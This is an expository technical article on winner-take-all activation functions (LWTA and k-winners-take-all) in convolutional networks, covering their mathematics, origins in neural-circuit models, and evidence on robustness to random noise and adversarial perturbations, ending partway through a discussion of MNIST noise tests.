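# Winner-take-all activations and the robustness of convolutional networks to input noise

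## How winner selection works and what it is meant to resist

A winner-take-all activation is a step inside a neural network that compares the outputs of many units, passes on the largest and sets the others to zero. The idea comes from 1970s models of nerve circuits. Since about 2019, several research groups have used it in image and speech classifiers, hoping that a classifier will keep its answer when its input changes slightly. Whether this works depends on the version of the rule and the kind of input change, and the published studies differ on both.

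An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs one score per label. Most of the networks in these studies are convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights (5 by 5, say), and slides every filter across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern, perhaps an edge at a certain angle, so each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, called a feature map or channel. The next layer does the same to the stack of feature maps. Near the end, one or more dense layers, in which every unit receives every value from the layer below, turn the maps into scores.

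This multiplying and adding is linear, and a stack of linear steps is equivalent to one linear step, which is too simple to tell a cat from a dog. The network therefore needs a non-linear function between its layers, called the activation function.

### Four rules on the same six numbers

The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(x) = max(0, x), which replaces every negative value with zero. It treats each value independently of its neighbours.

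Max-pooling divides a layer's output into groups, typically small squares of neighbouring positions in one feature map, then compares the values in each group and passes on only the largest. Most networks use it to shrink the maps, alongside an activation function.

Local winner-takes-all (LWTA) also divides the output into groups and finds the largest value in each. But it keeps that value in its original position and sets the others to zero, so the output stays the same length and the next layer still receives information about which unit won.

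k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) drops the groups. It ranks the whole output of the layer, keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, write it as φ_k(y)_j = y_j if y_j is among the k largest elements of y, and 0 otherwise. If several values tie for the last place, the one with the lowest index gets it.

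Take a layer with six outputs, (3.0, 2.1, 2.0, 0.5, 0.2, −1.0), and let k = 2 and the groups be consecutive pairs.

| Rule | Output | Non-zero values |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (3.0, 2.1, 2.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0) | 5 |
| k-WTA, k = 2 | (3.0, 2.1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| LWTA, pairs | (3.0, 0, 2.0, 0, 0.2, 0) | 3 |
| Max-pooling, pairs | (3.0, 2.0, 0.2) | 3 |

It is only loosely true that LWTA "keeps the strongest responses". It discards 2.1, the second-largest number in the layer, because 2.1 is paired with 3.0, and it keeps 0.2 because its partner is even smaller. k-WTA keeps 2.1 and discards 0.2.

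LWTA also differs from ReLU in how it treats negative values. ReLU always sets them to zero, whereas LWTA passes a negative value if it is the largest in its group, so from the pair (−1, −2) it passes −1. *Compete to Compute* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2013), which brought LWTA into deep learning, points out that two ReLU units can both be on or both be off, whereas exactly one unit of an LWTA pair carries the signal forward, and the training error flows back through that same unit. k-WTA has no fixed cut-off at zero either. Its threshold is the k-th largest value, so with k = 6 in the example it would pass every value, including −1.0, and the layer would be linear.

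ReLU and max-pooling are continuous, and a small change in an input changes the output by a similar amount. LWTA and k-WTA are discontinuous, so a small change can make the outputs jump by switching the winners. In the example, raising the third value from 2.0 to 2.11 changes k-WTA's second winner, so the second output falls from 2.1 to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 2.11. Before the change, the winning margin, which is the gap between the weakest winner and the strongest loser, was only 0.1.

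Layers differ in size, so a fixed k would keep a larger share of the outputs in a small layer than in a large one. Xiao and colleagues therefore set a sparsity ratio γ between 0 and 1, the share of a layer's N outputs that may stay non-zero, and compute k = ⌊γN⌋. The example has γ = 1/3. They use one γ for the whole network because they found no clear gain from varying it. Ahmad and Scheinkman vary the ratio by layer in *How Can We Be So Dense?* (2019). Their larger network for handwritten digits keeps 8.7% of the outputs in its first convolutional layer, 29.3% in the second and 14.3% in the dense layer that follows. They also raise k by 50% after training, so the network is less sparse when tested than when trained. In LWTA, the share depends on the group size, with pairs keeping half of the units and groups of four keeping a quarter.

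Ahmad and Scheinkman add a step they call boosting. Without it, a few units tend to win for nearly every input while the rest learn little. For the ranking only, boosting multiplies each unit's value by exp(β(â − d)), where d is the share of recent inputs for which the unit won, â is the target share and β is 1.0 or 1.5. The winners are therefore not always the units with the largest values. Suppose the third unit of the example has won for only 10% of recent inputs against a target of 33%, and the second is on target. With β = 1.5, the third is ranked at about 2.8 instead of 2.0, so it beats the second and passes on its original 2.0.

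### Which units compete in a convolutional network

A convolutional layer outputs a block of numbers, C channels by H rows by W columns, and the network's designer has to choose which numbers compete with each other.

Xiao and colleagues flatten the whole block into one list of C·H·W numbers and keep the k largest. They also considered applying the rule to each channel separately, but report that the single list was the simplest option and the most effective in their experiments. Ahmad and Scheinkman also rank across the layer, but after max-pooling, so only the largest value from each pooling window is ranked. They count how often units win per filter, because all positions in a map share the same filter.

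*Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies the competition within each channel, across positions. Each feature map keeps its K strongest responses, ranked by absolute value, so a strongly negative response can win. On the six numbers above with K = 4, this rule would keep −1.0 and drop 0.5, while ordinary k-WTA would keep 0.5 and drop −1.0.

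The main design choice in local winner-take-all (LWTA) is which units compete with each other. In *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021) make whole feature maps compete in small groups. One map in each group keeps all its values, and the others are set entirely to zero. The winner is drawn at random, with stronger maps more likely to win. Srivastava and colleagues' one convolutional network for digits used ordinary ReLU and max-pooling in its two convolutional layers and LWTA pairs only in the two dense layers on top, so their results contain no evidence about LWTA between feature maps.

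Two feature maps with four positions each are enough to show how these arrangements differ. Let map A be (9, 8, 7, 1) and map B be (2, 6, 4, 3), and let every rule keep four of the eight values.

| Who competes | Map A after | Map B after | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values in the layer, top 4 | (9, 8, 7, 0) | (0, 6, 0, 0) | Xiao and colleagues; Ahmad and Scheinkman, after pooling |
| Positions within each map, top 2 | (9, 8, 0, 0) | (0, 6, 4, 0) | Li and colleagues |
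| Whole maps, one winner per pair | (9, 8, 7, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Panousis and colleagues, with a random draw |

All three rows have the same sparsity, but they differ in what the next layer receives and in how far a disturbance can spread. Under layer-wide competition, a spurious bright spot in one corner can displace a winner in another feature map at the far side of the image. If each map has its own competition, the damage stays within that map, but a map whose pattern is absent from the image must still keep K winners, which may be little more than noise. A robustness result for one arrangement is weak evidence about the others, even when they are all called "winner-take-all" or "top-k".

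### Where the idea came from

Grossberg (1973), in *Contour Enhancement, Short Term Memory, and Constancies in Reverberating Neural Networks*, analysed circuits in which each nerve cell excites itself and inhibits the others. What such a circuit does to a pattern of activity depends on its signal function f, the strength of the signal that a cell with activity w sends out. The later review by Grossberg (2013), in *Recurrent neural networks*, puts the reasoning into one equation. Let x be the total activity, X_i the share of it that belongs to cell i, and B the ceiling on a cell's activity. After the outside input has stopped,

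dX_i/dt = B · X_i · Σ_k X_k [h(X_i x) − h(X_k x)], where h(w) = f(w)/w.

If f grows faster than linearly, as w² does, then h rises with w. The bracket is then positive for the most active cell against every weaker one, so its share grows until it holds all the activity and is the winner. Small stray activity also dies away. If f is linear, the bracket is zero, the shares never change, and the circuit amplifies noise as much as signal. If f flattens out, the differences between cells disappear. An S-shaped f falls between these cases and creates a level of activity that Grossberg named the quenching threshold. Activity below it dies out, and the pattern above it survives with its contrasts sharpened.

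This is probably the source of the intuition that winner selection suppresses noise. But the noise in these theorems is weak activity inside the circuit. The theorems don't cover whether a classifier would still read a speckled photograph correctly, and a disturbance strong enough to lift a wrong cell above the others would make that cell the winner.

*On the K-Winners-Take-All Network* (Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa, 1988), a conference paper printed in 1989, generalised the circuit from one winner to K. Each of N nodes inhibits all the others equally, and every node receives the same outside input, 2K − N, which fixes the number of winners. If four nodes start at (0.3, −0.4, 0.7, 0.1) and K = 2, the network settles with the first and third positive and the other two negative. The proof relies on no two nodes swapping order as the network settles. The output marks only which nodes won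 and loses their starting values of 0.3 and 0.7, whereas the modern activation passes the winners' values on. Xiao and colleagues call their k-WTA a natural generalisation of this yes-or-no version.

Srivastava and colleagues applied local winner-take-all (LWTA) competition to networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. They wanted to improve accuracy and reduce catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose its first task while learning a second, rather than defend against attack. In their main experiment on forgetting, they trained networks on the digits 0 to 4, then on 5 to 9, and then returned to the first set. Error on that set had risen from 1.55% to 6.12% with LWTA, compared with 1.30% to 16.63% with ReLU and 1.38% to 57.84% with the older sigmoid units. They explain the difference by suggesting that different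 inputs activate different subsets of units, so training on a new task leaves much of what the network used for the old one unchanged. This explanation concerns interference between tasks and does not directly address noise in an image.

Around the same time, Makhzani and Frey used winner selection in autoencoders, which are networks trained without labels to compress an input into a code and then reconstruct the input from it. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2014), the network's only non-linear step is keeping the k largest code values. Makhzani and Frey argue that a small amount of noise in the input should leave the selected features roughly unchanged, provided that the learned features are not too similar. That is closer to the modern claim than anything in the LWTA paper, although their aim was better features for classification. The convolutional version in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*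 (2015) keeps the single largest value in each feature map, and then, for each filter, only the largest few per cent of those winners across a batch of training images. After training, they switch the competition off and use plain ReLU, because that classified better. Any robustness in such a network would have to come from its learned weights, since no winner selection takes place on test images.

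Input disturbance became the main subject only in 2019, in two separate lines of work. Ahmad and Scheinkman, at the company Numenta, wanted networks to resist random noise, while Xiao and colleagues wanted them to resist attackers.

### What can happen to the input

*Additive Gaussian noise* changes each pixel value by adding a separate random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Most values change a little and a few change a lot, but each noisy value still contains information about the original.

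*Impulse noise* replaces the values of a randomly chosen share of the pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. Ahmad and Scheinkman use it in their image test, where they set between 0 and 50% of the pixels, in steps of 5 percentage points, to a constant near white, two standard deviations above the mean intensity. They call this additive noise, but that term usually means noise added to the original values, so their results are not directly comparable with those of a Gaussian test. For speech, they blend the recording with white noise, A* = (1 − η)A + η·noise, which weakens the signal as well as adding noise.

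An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image, computed to cause a wrong answer. The attacker's budget defines how small the change must be. The most common kind lets no pixel value move by more than ε. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The popular budget ε = 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each value move up or down by as much as 8 on the original scale, so a mid-grey value of 128 may end up anywhere from 120 to 136. The attacker may change every colour value by the full ε at once, and the result still looks much like the original to a person. Other budgets limit the total size of the change instead, and a figure for one budget can't be converted into a figure for another.

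A *corruption* is a change to the input that wasn't designed to fool the network, such as blur, fog, compression damage or sensor noise. Collections of corruptions often include some Gaussian or impulse noise, so the line between corruptions and random noise is a little artificial, but blur and fog behave differently enough to need their own tests. Changed textures are a further case, for example a picture with the outline of one object and the surface of another. Li and colleagues write that robustness in deep-learning papers typically means resistance to attack, whereas they study resistance to misleading textures.

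Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated strength. If a network gets 9,000 of 10,000 images right and an attack at ε = 8/255 turns 5,000 of those into errors, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy under that attack is 40%. A better attack at the same ε might find errors in 3,000 more, which would lower the robust accuracy to 10%, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure. Accuracy under random noise or corruptions can be measured directly, because the disturbance doesn't depend on an attacker's skill.

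A network that tolerates heavy random noise can still be vulnerable to tiny deliberate changes. Suppose a single linear unit adds up n inputs with weights of equal size a, some positive and some negative. Independent random noise of standard deviation s on each input shifts the sum by roughly a·s·√n, because most of the individual shifts cancel. An attacker who can move each input by s can match the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, so nothing cancels and the sum shifts by a·s·n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072 values, so the attacker shifts the sum about 55 times as much as random noise of the same size.

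Robustness to adversarial attacks does not guarantee robustness to noise. A proof that no change within the attacker's budget ε alters the answer would also cover any noise that stays within ε. But with ε = 8/255, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 moves about three in four values by more than ε, and a thin fog can shift whole regions of an image by more than that too. Measured robust accuracy is also not such a proof, because it only counts the inputs on which one particular attack failed.

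Another reason for caution is that winner selection is meant to help in two opposite ways. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the network's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Xiao and colleagues want even a tiny change in the input to change which units win, so that the gradient at one point doesn't help the attacker at the next. This gives no protection against random noise, which doesn't follow the gradient, and if the changing winners affect robustness to noise at all, one would expect them to reduce it. Ahmad and Scheinkman instead hope that noise changes the layer's output little, so that a noisy input still matches the same patterns as a clean one.

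## The mathematical arguments: selection can steady a layer's output or make it jump

If a disturbance doesn't change which units win in a k-WTA layer, it alters only the winners' values, and the layer passes on less noise than a ReLU layer would. But the output jumps when even one winner is replaced, and the size of the jump has little to do with the size of the disturbance.

### While the winners stay the same

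If independent noise of standard deviation s slightly shifts each response in the earlier example vector, (3.0, 2.1, 2.0, 0.5, 0.2, −1.0), ReLU passes on five shifted values. With k = 2, k-WTA passes on only two, because a losing unit outputs zero whether its response is 0.5 or 0.51. The expected squared change in the output is 5s² for ReLU and 2s² for k-WTA. k-WTA also passes on less signal, so it is fairer to divide these figures by the squared length of the output, which is 17.7 for ReLU and 13.4 for k-WTA. The results are 0.28s² and 0.15s², so k-WTA still passes on only about half as much noise relative to signal.

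All of this assumes that the noise doesn't change which units win. Here the weakest winner's response is 2.1 and the strongest loser's is 2.0, a margin of 0.1. In the worst case, noise lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount, so they cannot swap if every response moves by less than half the margin, or 0.05. Larger shifts can also be harmless, since raising both responses by 0.3 preserves their order. But independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each response swaps these two units about 8% of the time.

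Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, proved a guarantee of the same shape for a different kind of sparse layer. Their encoder describes an input x as a combination of learned patterns, called atoms, by finding the code z that minimises ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The columns of D are the atoms, and λ is the price of using non-zero values, so most of the code is zero. A linear classifier then reads the code. In place of the winning margin there is an "encoder gap" τ, which measures how far the inactive atoms are from entering the code. The predicted label can't change under any perturbation of length ν as long as

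ν ≤ min{ τ/2, ρ·√(1 − η)/c }.

Here ρ is the lead of the top label over the runner-up, c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two labels, and η is smaller when the atoms overlap less. The attacker can therefore succeed either by changing the code substantially or by overcoming the classifier's lead. On handwritten digits, with 256 atoms and 200 test images, the guarantee covered about as many images as randomized smoothing, a standard method that certifies a classifier from its answers on many noisy copies of the input.

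This proof applies to the sparse encoder, not to k-WTA. In the encoder, an atom enters the code at a value of zero and grows from there, so the code never jumps. Sulam and colleagues can therefore let a few atoms near the threshold enter or leave the code and compute the gap from the rest. The same allowance doesn't work for k-WTA, because a newly selected unit enters at full strength. Raising λ widens the gap but makes the code cruder, and no certified radius can exceed λ/2.

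Silent units also help in ordinary ReLU networks. The usual worst-case measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. In *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, Muthukumar and Sulam (2022) observe that a unit far below zero stays off for every input within some radius. Within that radius, one can delete the unit from the weight matrices before bounding the sensitivity, which makes the bound two to three times smaller than the global one in typical settings. They work out these results for fully connected networks and leave convolutional ones for later work. The benefit of silent units therefore doesn't depend on competition. k-WTA at a low sparsity ratio silences more units, but its selection rule can make the layer's output jump.

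### Why a random pattern rarely matches a sparse one

Ahmad and Scheinkman start with a unit in the next layer, which multiplies the incoming values by its weights, sums the products and responds strongly if the total is high. They treat this as matching the incoming pattern against a stored one. The unit should respond strongly to a damaged copy of its stored pattern but not to unrelated patterns, and they argue that sparse patterns in a large layer make both possible.

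The argument is easiest with units that are simply on or off. Let the layer have n units, let the stored pattern have s of them on, and count a match when an incoming pattern shares at least θ of those. Write C(n, a) for the number of ways to choose a units out of n. The number of patterns with a active units that share exactly b with the stored one is C(s, b)·C(n − s, a − b), where the two factors count the choices inside and outside the stored pattern. If every incoming pattern is equally likely, the probability of a false match is

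P = Σ C(s, b)·C(n − s, a − b) / C(n, a), summed over b from θ upwards.

If each pattern has four active units and the threshold is two, a copy that has lost two of its active units still matches. For n = 20, 6 × 120 = 720 patterns share exactly two active units with a given pattern, 4 × 16 = 64 share three, and one shares all four.

| Units in the layer | Patterns that match | All four-unit patterns | Probability of a false match |
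|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 785 | 4,845 | 16.2% |
| 100 | 27,745 | 3,921,225 | 0.71% |
| 200 | 115,445 | 64,684,950 | 0.18% |

The tolerance for damage is the same in all three rows, and only the false matches become rarer. The active share also falls down the table, from 20% to 2%, but a larger layer reduces false matches even when the share stays at 20%. With 20 active units out of 100 and a threshold of 10, the probability of a false match is only 0.065%. Size does not help when patterns are dense. If half of the layer is on, a random pattern shares at least two units with the stored four about 69% of the time, whether the layer has 100 units or 200.

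Two earlier papers laid the groundwork. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2015) shows that a lower threshold θ tolerates more noise but admits more false matches. In one of its examples, with 4 active units and θ = 2, a false match occurs once in 14,587 trials. With 20 active units and θ = 10 in a layer of the same size, the rate falls below one in 10¹³, although both settings tolerate 50% damage. *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2016) adds the opposite error, in which a noisy copy of the right pattern fails to match. This can't happen if the noise removes at most s − θ of the s stored units. If it removes more, a miss is possible but can still be very unlikely. For example, when 30 units are stored as a sample of the full pattern and θ = 12, noise affecting 60 of the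 full pattern's active units causes a miss less than once in 10⁷ trials.

Ahmad and Scheinkman acknowledge that the formula assumes all patterns are equally likely. If ten patterns make up most of a network's input, they note, the error rate can't fall much below 10%, however large the layer is. They therefore add boosting, which spreads the wins more evenly across units.

Real activations also vary in size, and a single very large shared value can push a match over the threshold by itself. They had no simple formula for this case, so they simulated it, drawing 32 non-zero weights between −1/32 and 1/32 and positive inputs of a similar scale. The false-match rate again fell rapidly as the layer grew, but it rose significantly when they fixed n at 1,000 and scaled up the inputs relative to the weights.

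Sparse weights matter as well as sparse activations. In their digit network, each unit of the dense layer has non-zero weights to only 30% of the units below, and in one speech network to 10%. The convolutional filters have no such restriction. Xiao and colleagues change only the activation function and leave the weights dense, so the formula describes their networks less well.

There is a larger gap in the argument, in my reading of what it needs, that a formula about patterns cannot fill.

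This argument starts with a pattern that noise has already damaged and calculates how much damage the next layer can tolerate. It does not cover how much a given amount of pixel noise changes the set of winners, which depends on how many responses lie close to the threshold.

### What happens when two units swap

Xiao and colleagues build on exactly the event that the stability argument has to rule out. Let the responses change smoothly until the weakest winner i and the strongest loser j meet at a common value x*. An instant earlier, unit i was passing on x* and unit j was passing on zero. An instant later it is the other way round. If W_i and W_j are the columns of weights that carry the two units' outputs into the next layer, the next layer's input jumps by

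(W_j − W_i)·x*.

This expression does not include the size of the disturbance, and an arbitrarily small change can make the output jump if the two responses were already close.

In the example vector, the responses of units 2 and 3 are equal at x* = 2.1. A unit in the next layer with weight 1 on unit 1, 0.5 on unit 2, −0.5 on unit 3 and zero on the rest initially receives 3.0 + 0.5 × 2.1 = 4.05. If the third response rises from 2.0 to 2.11, unit 3 replaces unit 2 and the total drops to 3.0 − 0.5 × 2.11 = 1.945. The swap itself changes the total by (−0.5 − 0.5) × 2.1 = −2.1, and the remaining drop of 0.005 comes from the third response rising from 2.1 to 2.11. Under ReLU, the same disturbance would have changed the total by only 0.055.

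ReLU units also switch on and off, but they do so at zero, so a unit's output shrinks gradually before it switches off. A k-WTA unit's output drops to zero from x*, which may be large.

The example also shows why an attacker who follows the gradient has trouble. At the original vector, unit 3 is a loser, so the derivative of the next unit's total with respect to unit 3 is exactly zero. The attacker therefore can't tell from the gradient that raising unit 3's response by a little over 0.1 would cut the total in half, but would discover this by trying the change.

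A smaller sparsity ratio γ makes each jump larger, because the threshold, which is the k-th largest value, is higher when k is smaller. If the responses follow a standard normal distribution, the threshold is 1.28 at γ = 0.1 and 0.84 at γ = 0.2. At γ = 0.5 it is zero, so k-WTA behaves almost exactly like ReLU.

### How small a change is enough

Theorem 1 of Xiao and colleagues is meant to show that large jumps are everywhere, since rare ones would hardly hinder an attacker. For a layer with l units and an input x of m numbers, the theorem compares the activation pattern A(Wx + b), which is the set of winners for x, with the pattern for another input x′.

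Multiplying every pixel by the same positive factor multiplies every response by that factor when the biases b are zero, so the winners stay the same. The theorem therefore ignores changes along x and measures only the perpendicular distance d(x, x′). If the layer is wide enough,

l ≥ Ω( (m/(γβ)) · log(m/(γβ)) ),

then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ over the random weights, A(Wx + b) ≠ A(Wx′ + b) for every x′ with d²(x, x′)/‖x‖² ≥ β. The symbol Ω hides a constant factor. In words, once the layer is wide enough, every sufficiently large change of direction alters at least one winner, and a wider layer lowers the size that counts as sufficient.

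The proof uses the fact that a wide layer has many units just above the threshold and many just below it. Scale x and x′ to length 1 and let α be their inner product, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. If unit i responds to x with X_i, it responds to x′ with αX_i + √(1 − α²)·Y_i, where Y_i is an independent random number. Almost certainly, Y is clearly negative for some unit just above the threshold and positive for some unit just below it, and the two change places. The chance that no such pair exists shrinks exponentially with l. Xiao and colleagues then cover all possible directions of x′ with a fine net of test points and add up the chances of failure. The number of test points grows exponentially with m, so the required width also grows with m.

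The formal version assumes a single layer with independent Gaussian weights, zero biases and γ below 0.48. Such weights describe a network before training, and even then a convolutional layer's weights aren't independent, because each filter repeats across the image. The bound also requires far more units than practical layers have. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, m is 3,072. With γ = 0.1 and β = 0.01 (a change one-tenth as long as the image vector), the formula requires about 46 million units even if the hidden constant is only 1. An attack with ε = 8/255 usually makes a smaller change, which would require more units.

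The theorem is still relevant, because it covers the worst-case direction an input could take, and a typical direction needs far fewer units. But a changed pattern may mean only one new winner among thousands, and the theorem sets no minimum for how far the output moves. Lowering γ enlarges the jumps but also raises the width that the theorem requires, so the jumps may become sparser. Xiao and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why robust accuracy in their tests peaked at an intermediate γ. They also give a second theorem on why networks with so many jumps can still learn.

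### How the two effects compare in a wide layer

A rough calculation can compare the steadying effect with the jumps. It is only an illustration and comes from none of these papers. It assumes a layer of 65,536 units (64 feature maps of 32 by 32 positions) whose responses are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With γ = 0.1, the layer keeps the 6,553 largest responses, and the threshold is about 1.28.

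Near that threshold there are about 11,500 responses per unit of value, so neighbouring responses are typically 0.00009 apart. The half-margin rule therefore guarantees that the winners stay the same only if no response moves by more than about 0.00004, which is too small to be useful in practice. Competition in pairs looks much safer, because two independent standard normal responses differ by 2/√π ≈ 1.13 on average.

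Now add independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 to every response.

| Rule | Active units that drop out | Squared change, as a share of squared output |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| LWTA, pairs | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 7.0% | 8.0% |

The k-WTA layer loses only 7% of its winners, yet its output changes about eight times as much as ReLU's in relative terms. The winners that keep their places account for only about 0.3 of the 8 percentage points of change, so the predicted noise reduction occurs, but the swaps outweigh it. Each swap removes a value of about 1.3 and inserts a similar value elsewhere. ReLU loses active units as often as paired LWTA does, but those units were already close to zero.

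On these assumptions, k-WTA compares worse with ReLU as the noise gets smaller, even though it is supposed to suppress small disturbances. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the squared change is about 0.7% for k-WTA and 0.01% for ReLU. ReLU's squared change shrinks in proportion to the square of the noise, whereas the number of swaps in k-WTA shrinks only in proportion to the noise, and each swap changes the output as much as before.

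The damage also grows with depth if the weights are random. When the clean and noisy outputs pass through a second and a third such layer, each with independent weights, the share of replaced winners rises from 7% to about 20% and then 36%. In a stack of random ReLU layers, the relative disturbance stays at about 1%. This fits Xiao and colleagues' claim that a slight change in an early layer can change the winners in later ones.

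Ahmad and Scheinkman could fairly reply that 93% of the winners remain after the noise, and that a matcher that tolerates losing half its pattern would still find a match. A next-layer unit whose weights line up with the original output loses only about 3.5% of its total, while the total of a unit with random weights shifts by about 28% of its usual size. So whether the same 8% change is minor or serious depends on what the next layer has learned to detect, and the random-weight model doesn't include learning.

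Training could change the picture in several ways:

- It could thin out the crowd at the threshold, so that responses are either clearly high or clearly low and few winners are at risk.
- Units that often swap could acquire similar outgoing weights. The difference W_j − W_i would then be small, and so would the jump.
- Noise in neighbouring responses is not independent in a real convolutional layer, because overlapping filters read the same pixels. Noise that two competitors share cancels out of the comparison between them.
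- Filters that fit the structure of real images add up signal from many pixels while the noise partly cancels, so a given amount of pixel noise may shift the responses by much less than 0.1 of their spread.

None of these is guaranteed, and training could also push the other way. The available evidence on trained networks comes from Xiao and colleagues, who plotted the loss, the quantity an attacker tries to raise, around a test photograph. They moved the image along the gradient and along a random direction, and computed the loss at 2,500 points. The loss surface was jagged for k-WTA networks with γ = 0.1 and much smoother for ReLU networks. The k-WTA surface became smoother at larger γ. Training had evidently not removed the jumps in the networks with γ = 0.1. But a jagged loss doesn't necessarily mean a wrong label, so the plots don't show how accurate the networks are on noisy images.

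### Hiding the gradient and resisting noise

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes k-WTA as an activation designed to mask gradients, with small input changes causing large jumps in the predictions. Xiao and colleagues would dispute the word "mask", since they say they make the gradient undefined rather than hide it. The distinction hardly matters for random noise, which doesn't follow the gradient.

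Moving the network's errors further away from its inputs would be another matter. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work out how the two are linked. For a linear classifier that makes errors at a rate μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the nearest error lies at distance

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a 32-by-32 colour image lies 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. For any classifier at all, linear or not, the same expression is an upper limit on the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error, provided that μ is below one half. A defence that pushes errors beyond that limit has to reduce the error rate in noise as well.

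A defence that only obstructs the search for errors need not improve accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for large photographs, among them JPEG compression and random resizing, which other researchers had already found to work by masking gradients. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The tests did not include k-WTA, so this is evidence about gradient masking in general. The link between robustness to small perturbations and accuracy in noise is also imperfect, because one digit classifier trained on images altered by an attacker gained the first without the second. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's strongly non-linear behaviour.

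The claim that k-WTA suppresses small perturbations is therefore different from the claim that it destroys the gradient. Suppression would be a reason to expect resistance to random noise, if a trained network's winners are stable enough or its later layers tolerate enough change in them. Destroying the gradient gives no reason to expect that resistance, even if it protects the network well against attackers who rely on gradients.

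## Tests with random noise

Direct tests of k-WTA under random noise have used the small tasks of recognizing handwritten digits and single spoken words. The sparse networks clearly beat ordinary ones on both. There seem to be no such tests on photographs, so the closest evidence comes from networks that combine winner selection, or something like it, with several other changes.

### The k-winners layer

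Ahmad and Scheinkman call their activation a k-winners layer. It ranks the units by their boosted values but outputs the winners' original values. After each input, it updates each unit's winning rate d to (1 − α)d + α if the unit won and to (1 − α)d if it lost.

The constant α sets how quickly old results lose influence. With α = 0.1, for example, a unit with a winning rate of 10% moves to 19% after a win and to 9% after a loss. During training, the error signal passes back only through the winners, unchanged.

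The boost factor is exp(β(â − d)), where â is the target share of wins and d is the unit's actual share. It lowers the sums of units that win often much more than it raises the sums of units that rarely win. With the third layer's target of 14.3% and β = 1.5, it multiplies the sum by only 1.24 for a unit that never wins, but by 0.28 for a unit that always wins. Ahmad and Scheinkman use batches of only about four images in the first pass through the data, so the winning rates update often and settle early. *A neuromorphic model of the insect visual system for natural image processing* (2026) describes a similar rule, which tracks how often each neuron is active and adjusts the activations before picking the winners.

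The larger of the two sparse digit networks has 32 filters in its first convolutional layer, 64 in its second, and 700 units in a dense layer, followed by an ordinary output layer. If pooling takes the maximum over two-by-two squares, there are about 400 winners out of 4,608 in the first layer, 300 out of 1,024 in the second, and 100 out of 700 in the dense layer. Because 30% of the dense layer's weights are non-zero, each of its units takes input from about 307 of the values below it. Sparse weights inside the convolutional filters made no difference, which Ahmad and Scheinkman attribute to the filters' small size.

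Raising k by 50% after training lets 150 of the 700 units pass on their values, instead of 100. The stated reason is slightly better accuracy, but the change could also help against noise, because a unit that ranks 95th on the clean image can drop to 140th on the noisy one and still be included. There are no published noise scores with k kept at its training value, so the size of this effect is unknown.

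### Digits with bright specks

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, white on black, in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Ahmad and Scheinkman made eleven copies of its 10,000 test images, each with a different level of impulse noise, from 0 to 50% of the pixels. Their "near white" noise value is about three-quarters of the way from black to white, judging by the usual mean and spread of MNIST pixels.

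Their noise score is the number of correct answers over all eleven copies. Dividing it by 110,000 gives the mean accuracy.

| Network | Noise score | Mean accuracy | Spread over ten training runs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, dense | 74,569 | 67.8% | 2.9 points |
| One convolutional layer, sparse | 100,306 | 91.2% | 1.6 points |
| Two convolutional layers, dense | 97,040 | 88.2% | 2.6 points |
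| Two convolutional layers, sparse | 103,764 | 94.3% | 1.0 points |

One of the eleven copies has no noise. When that copy is excluded, the two-layer dense network scores about 87.1% and the sparse one about 93.9%, so the sparse network makes fewer than half as many errors. The dense networks were slightly more accurate on clean digits, so clean accuracy did not predict which network would handle noise better.

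The table also shows how much the noise score depends on ordinary design choices. Adding a second convolutional layer to the dense network raised its mean accuracy by 20.4 points, nearly as much as the 23.4-point lead of the sparse one-layer network over the dense one-layer network.

The dense and sparse networks differ in size as well as in sparsity. In the two-layer pair, the sparse network has 64 filters in its second layer and 700 dense-layer units, while the dense network has 30 and 1,000. In the one-layer pair, both networks have the same number of filters, but the sparse network has only 150 dense-layer units, compared with 1,000. With fewer units and sparse weights, that layer has about 194,000 non-zero weights, compared with 4.3 million in the dense network. Ahmad and Scheinkman report no dense network of the same size as either sparse one, so some of each gap in their results may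 come from size.

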